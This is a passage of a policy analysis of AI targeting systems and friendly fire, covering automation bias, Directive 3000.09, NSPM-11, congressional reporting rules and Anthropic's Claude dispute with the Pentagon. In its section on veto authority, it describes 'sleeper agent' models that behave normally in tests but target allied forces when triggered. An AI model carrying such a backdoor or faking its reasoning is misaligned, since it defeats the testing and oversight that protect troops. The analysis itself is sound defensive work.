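Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case in which the combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the Navy's official history, describes a more complicated failure. The ship had also received a military IFF code, probably from an F-14 on the ground, and an operator wrongly attached it to the airliner. Then the computer changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy jet descending far away. The captain asked about the old number and was told that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

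The crew overrode correct data, but the system had made the wrong data easy to find. A display that alerted the crew to the change of track number might have helped more than an order to trust the computer.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not tell the captain of the Vincennes because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a clearer picture.

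Designers could make it easier to stop a shot than to fire one. Any qualified person could stop a shot alone, but if there was evidence that a track was friendly or civilian, a second person would have to review that evidence before anyone fired. On the Vincennes, a second person would have had to confirm the aircraft's altitude before launch. The rule would not have saved the first jet the Gettysburg fired on, because the warning came too late, and it would sometimes delay a shot at a real missile. It also depends on the second person checking the data instead of repeating what the captain has said.

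### When the system shows only one option

Even a reviewer with time, evidence and freedom to refuse can judge only what the system shows. Talbert describes a commander looking at a screen full of buildings, with aircraft that have minutes of fuel left, when an AI highlights one building. The commander can approve or reject it but never sees the other candidates, because the software has already filtered them out. Talbert distinguishes this "triage trap" from automation bias, in which the person can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight.

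In one training exercise, Talbert helped play the enemy force, whose AI monitored hotel cameras. The AI missed an opponent who left by a side exit in a simple disguise, and it gave priority to other camera feeds. An analyst later found him by rewinding the footage and recognising his uneven walk. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how ranking the feeds can draw analysts away from the footage that would show the ranking was wrong.

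For friendly fire, the objection is strongest when the system hides other explanations for the same object. A reviewer who sees one proposed target can still ask whether it is a friend, but that is much harder if the screen shows "anti-ship missile" without noting that a returning jet with a failed transponder would look the same. Talbert would require systems to show competing explanations or explicit uncertainty, even if this makes them somewhat slower. For a track near a carrier, the software could always list the most plausible friendly explanation beside the hostile one, with the one fact that would distinguish them.

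The objection goes too far if it treats any selection as a loss of authority. Staff officers have always shortened lists before commanders saw them, and a reviewer with 1,000 unfiltered possibilities would have no time to judge any of them. A designer can give the reviewer access to the excluded items and arrange for someone who did not see the ranking to check a random sample regularly.

### How well the remedies work

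Training people on faulty advice is the most popular proposal. The West Point comparison suggests that it could reduce automation bias, but no study here randomly assigned people to train with or without planted errors. It may also have a side effect, since people in the Australian results who saw mistakes began to distrust correct labels. Good training would have to teach people when the system fails, for example by pairing each wrong hostile label caused by a dead transponder with a correct one on a real missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the Vincennes crew had a full year of training on its combat system, including simulated combat, but the crew had never experienced the pressure of a real fight.

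Showing source data has better experimental support, but the evidence is that it increases approvals, not that it reduces errors. When shown the data, the Israeli participants were as willing to approve the software's strikes as those based on human intelligence. That is an improvement only if the extra approvals are for correct targets. A review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A link to the latest image and a prompt to check its date would fit that finding better than a longer explanation.

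Horowitz and Kahn's experiment shows that a person can record a judgement within ten seconds, before seeing the machine's answer. It does not show that this order improves decisions, because no comparison group saw the advice first. Judging first would probably reduce automation bias and increase the rejection of correct advice. Talbert proposes a milder version, in which the analyst sees the recommendation first and the confidence score only after making an initial judgement. Talbert also suggests that whoever authorises a strike should write one sentence explaining why the target qualifies, but warns that people under pressure may turn this into a ritual. Talbert reports no measured effect for either proposal.

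More staff can help if they judge independently, so a second reviewer should not rely on the same summary as the first or know that the first approved the target. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day a second time would bring total review time to about 333 hours a day, which requires 14 people on duty at all times. Talbert would at least have different people find the target and authorise the strike, but accepts that small units may not have enough staff.

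The closest evidence on the effect of a slower tempo comes from the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's survey, where people had seven seconds instead of ten and one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden. They changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Because these rounds reduced both time and evidence, the result doesn't show how much an extra minute would help a crew. Air defence crews also can't slow down, and Talbert agrees that speed must take priority over some safeguards there.

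Armed forces could answer many of these questions by logging how long each review took, what evidence the reviewer opened, how often reviewers refused and whether the refusals proved right. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affected the people using them. A former senior official who had worked on deploying AI in combat suggested that the pace and urgency of the rollout might explain why.

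## Rules that could hold back an unsafe system

A programme manager can drop any of the measures described so far as a deadline approaches, unless a rule prevents it. The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, which sets policy for weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence from their operators.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may first find, identify and rank possible targets. Both are subject to a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment," a phrase the text does not define.

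The directive is more specific about testing. Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour. Later software changes require new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. The display must also clearly show operators the system's status, which the watch team on Gettysburg couldn't see when the ship's IFF was failing.

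All this is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", a term broad enough to include friendly fire. But the directive sets no maximum rate for them. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing them "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Two programmes could both comply even if one accepted one wrong hostile label per 1,000 friendly tracks and the other accepted one per 100,000.

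Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A prototype in operational use counts as fielded, so a programme can't avoid the second review by calling its product experimental.

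Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects rather than people and an operator can intervene. This second exemption probably covers Patriot and Aegis, the systems involved in the shootdowns of 2003 and 2024. The semi-autonomous exemption may apply too, because the crews decided to fire in the best-documented of those cases. The review therefore seems not to cover the weapons with the best-documented record of friendly fire, though they still have to pass the tests.

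Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver removes the senior review but leaves the rules on testing and human judgement in place. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for limited use of waivers and for transparent reviews. Even without a waiver, the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a statement that Breaking Defense quoted when the directive was released.

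On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) had described the January 2023 version as the latest, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. No revised text appears to have become public since then. The memorandum also requires annual reviews, which are a first for the directive according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

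Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. That is a fair account of its tone, but the memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and it gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard test methods.

### Software that recommends targets

The directive covers only weapon systems. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because it seems harmless when a person still authorises the strike, even if it has already shaped that person's choice.

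Whether the directive applies depends more on where the software runs than on what it does. If a missile launcher's own software ranks targets for an operator, the launcher is a semi-autonomous weapon and the testing rules apply. If the same ranking runs on a headquarters platform such as Maven, which fires nothing itself, the rules appear not to apply. A language model that labels a returning friendly jet hostile could lead to the same shot in both cases. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary, so a lawyer could argue that software that feeds information to a weapon is part of the weapon system. CSIS would settle the question by treating the whole targeting chain as a weapon system.

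Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive instead. Under their proposal:

- one named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI had generated the target;
- people would carefully review every such target at each stage;
- the software would keep logs and a readable record of the model's reasoning;
- lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

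If the person named as accountable has no time or evidence to check the target, naming them only decides in advance who takes the blame. The reasoning record is also doubtful, because a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, a problem that a plain log of inputs and outputs doesn't have.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but expects the restrictions to be hard to loosen as the technology improves.

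The wording may be too broad to enforce well. A program that forecasts weather over a target could materially influence a strike. Reviewers who must examine hundreds of such programs will have less time for the one that labels aircraft. A narrower rule could start with software whose errors the crew has no time to catch.

### Authority to block a system or switch it off

Even if the tests cover targeting software, someone has to act on a bad result. The Small Wars Journal article *Algorithmic Fratricide* says that programme managers can now acknowledge a red team's findings, declare the risk acceptable and field the system anyway. It proposes giving the red team the power to block fielding, which it says cybersecurity teams already have for networks. It doesn't say how often managers override such findings, so it is hard to judge how much a veto would change.

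Patriot shows why a simple veto might be overridden. Its well-known Mode IV weakness would have given a test team good grounds to block it before 2003. But Patriot also worked well against enemy missiles, and commanders would surely have demanded a waiver. A conditional approval would have been easier to defend. The team could have allowed shots at ballistic missiles but forbidden shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles until Mode IV worked. That condition would have saved the Tornado, but it would have left batteries more exposed to real anti-radiation missiles. It would not have saved the F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

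Even a team with full power to veto a system can't act on a fault that its tests miss. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in testing but act against their operators when a trigger appears, for example by targeting allied forces. They cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive adversarial testing.

This is one reason for contract terms on where data comes from. *Algorithmic Fratricide* proposes that suppliers document every source of training data and who has handled it, measure how well the system resists attack, and keep a tamper-proof log of sensor and model inputs. A supplier that couldn't show it had done this would receive no money for operational use. According to the article, the Pentagon's existing AI strategy already contains the requirement, but contracts don't enforce it.

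Developers of commercial language models would struggle to meet the first term because they train on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. The military could more realistically demand to know the origin of the data used to adapt a model for targeting and of the records the model reads in use. The time and source of a platoon's last position report matter more to its safety near an aim point than the origin of a web page in the training data.

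A log won't prevent the first incident, but it could help prevent a second. *Algorithmic Fratricide* notes that the 2003 failure was in a single battery, whereas every unit running the same AI model would share its faults. Once engineers had used the log to find the cause, they could fix all of those units.

In the meantime a commander may need to switch the model off. The article recommends deciding beforehand which battalion and brigade commanders can do so, how their staff return to manual work and how they preserve the evidence. If the 20 people who handle targeting with Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps had to work by hand at the 2003 rate, they could manage about 1 percent of the load, so a commander in the middle of a battle would be very reluctant to order a shutdown. The authority to do so is more credible if staff regularly practise without the model and know which event should trigger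 a shutdown, such as the model labelling a confirmed friend as hostile.

### Reporting to Congress

Some rules block a system until someone fixes it or grants an exception, while others let it proceed but require a report to people who might object. Congress has mostly chosen reporting requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US military policy.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires it to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 as well. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the Pentagon must describe the weapon, explain why it granted the waiver and state how long it expects the waiver to last. LawAI, a legal research group, counts this requirement among the 2026 act's particularly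 important AI provisions.

Officials who must justify waivers in writing may ask for fewer, and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon it dislikes. But the duties to justify and report waivers don't delay fielding, and they don't seem to cover a language model on a platform like Maven. If the directive doesn't apply to the model, the Pentagon has no waiver to justify or report.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act goes further. It would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let operators intervene, include a manual fallback, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

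Putting the tests into law would also stop the Pentagon's new waiver board from setting them aside. But the draft would rely on the Pentagon's test office to check performance against adaptive enemies, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the duty to report them could make later designs safer. If crews catch 19 of every 20 wrong hostile labels, the repository would receive 19 near misses for each mistaken attack, and engineers could learn about a fault long before it killed anyone. The repository would also begin to supply the error rates that nobody has published. Crews will report near misses honestly only if doing so doesn't damage their careers.

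In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's efforts in July but found important gaps in how they would protect civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits in the act.

One section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would prohibit trainee pilots from operating the T-7, the Air Force's new training jet, "pending testing and corrective actions". Congress could restrict a targeting model in the same way. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the act on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). It was still a bill at that point, and negotiators may have changed or dropped the AI provisions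 in the committee drafts.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude

Suppliers can also try to restrict what the military does with their products. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, write that Pentagon officials called the limits "woke AI" that obstructed national security. (Their paper also treats Claude as the likely source of the Minab target, which no published finding supports.)

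The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

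Anthropic's limits would probably have done little to prevent friendly fire even if the Pentagon had accepted them. A ban on autonomous weapons doesn't cover a model that labels a track for a crew who then decide to fire. It would cover a model that made the firing decision itself, a use that *Hallucinating the Firing Solution* also opposes, but there is no public evidence that the military tried to use Claude that way.

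The larger weakness is that the customer can switch suppliers. By September Maven had moved to other companies' models, so the use continued without the limits. NSPM-11 makes such limits even harder to maintain. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to restrict government use.

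Under one of those policies, no company may have the ability to disable a military AI system, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes sense for safety. A supplier that switched off a model during a missile attack could leave a crew without information it relied on, and earlier tests would no longer apply after an unannounced update. But the policy also prevents the supplier from stopping a failing system. A contract could restore part of that protection by requiring the supplier to warn the military promptly of any serious fault and having a named commander decide whether to switch the model off. The memorandum doesn't seem to forbid such a term.

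### Has any rule stopped a system?

| Rule | What it changes | Public record of stopping an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, testing and display rules | Design and testing of weapons | None known |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Design and testing of some autonomous weapons | None known |
| Test team with a veto | Testing, and the design of systems that fail | Proposal only |
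| Contract terms on data and logging | Design where the software must keep logs, otherwise paperwork | Proposal only |
| Commander who can switch off the model | Use after fielding | Proposal only |
| Reports under the 2025 and 2026 acts | Paperwork | None known |
| Senate committee's 2027 draft | Design and testing, if enacted | Not in force |
| Supplier's limits | Permitted uses | None known |

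The directive may be useful even though there are no known refusals. A developer who expects a refusal may redesign a weapon or abandon it before the senior officials see it, and such cases leave no public record. The Pentagon could settle much of the question by publishing how many weapons it reviewed, approved, sent back for changes and exempted by waiver, even without naming them.

The Pentagon removed one language model, Claude, from Maven over the terms of use. No one has reported that Claude failed a test. The case shows that the military can withdraw a widely used model within months when it has a strong enough reason.

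### The case for speed

Holding a useful system back can also kill people. Better defences might have saved the six American soldiers whom an Iranian drone killed in Kuwait in March. The Pentagon has since tried to buy counter-drone weapons faster. In October, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November version of the guidance as an attempt to reform approvals that have historically been lengthy.

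Directive 3000.09 is unlikely to be the main cause of that delay, since its senior review already exempts most supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against such attacks. Ordinary testing and purchasing take time too, and a rule that adds to them needs to save more lives than it costs. Let D be the delay in weeks and s the number of lives the system would save each week. Let q be the chance that the extra testing finds and removes a fault that would otherwise reach the field, and L the number of friendly deaths that fault would cause. The delay is worthwhile when:

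**q × L > D × s**

Suppose that testing takes six weeks and the system would save one life every two weeks. The delay then leads to three deaths that the system would have prevented. If the fault would kill 20 people and testing has a 10 percent chance of finding it, testing saves two lives on average, which is too few to justify the delay. If the chance is 20 percent, testing saves four lives on average and the delay is justified. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out civilians and the effect on the war, but the example shows why the same testing requirement can be sensible in one month and harmful in another. In peacetime the system would save almost no lives, so delaying it for testing would lead to almost no deaths.

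There are also usually options between full testing and none. At the same rate of half a life lost per week of delay, a two-day automated test would mean about 0.14 lives lost, and twelve weeks of crew trials would mean six. After the automated test, a commander in an urgent war could use the model to plan strikes far from friendly troops, but keep it out of ground support and air defence until the crew trials finish.

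The other argument for speed is competition with rivals. NSPM-11 states that competitors are fielding military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Küsters and Conradie, who favour stronger controls, accept that adopting limits alone would put the West at a disadvantage unless other countries made commitments it could verify. Their argument is stronger for limits that protect other people than for tests that protect a force's own troops, because an army that skips friendly-fire tests gets its weapons sooner but takes the first losses if those weapons fail.

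When a force fields a system faster, it relies more on the person who approves the strike. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under manual control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony was expert opinion rather than measurement, but it weakens the argument that a force can safely shorten testing because a person will catch whatever the tests miss.
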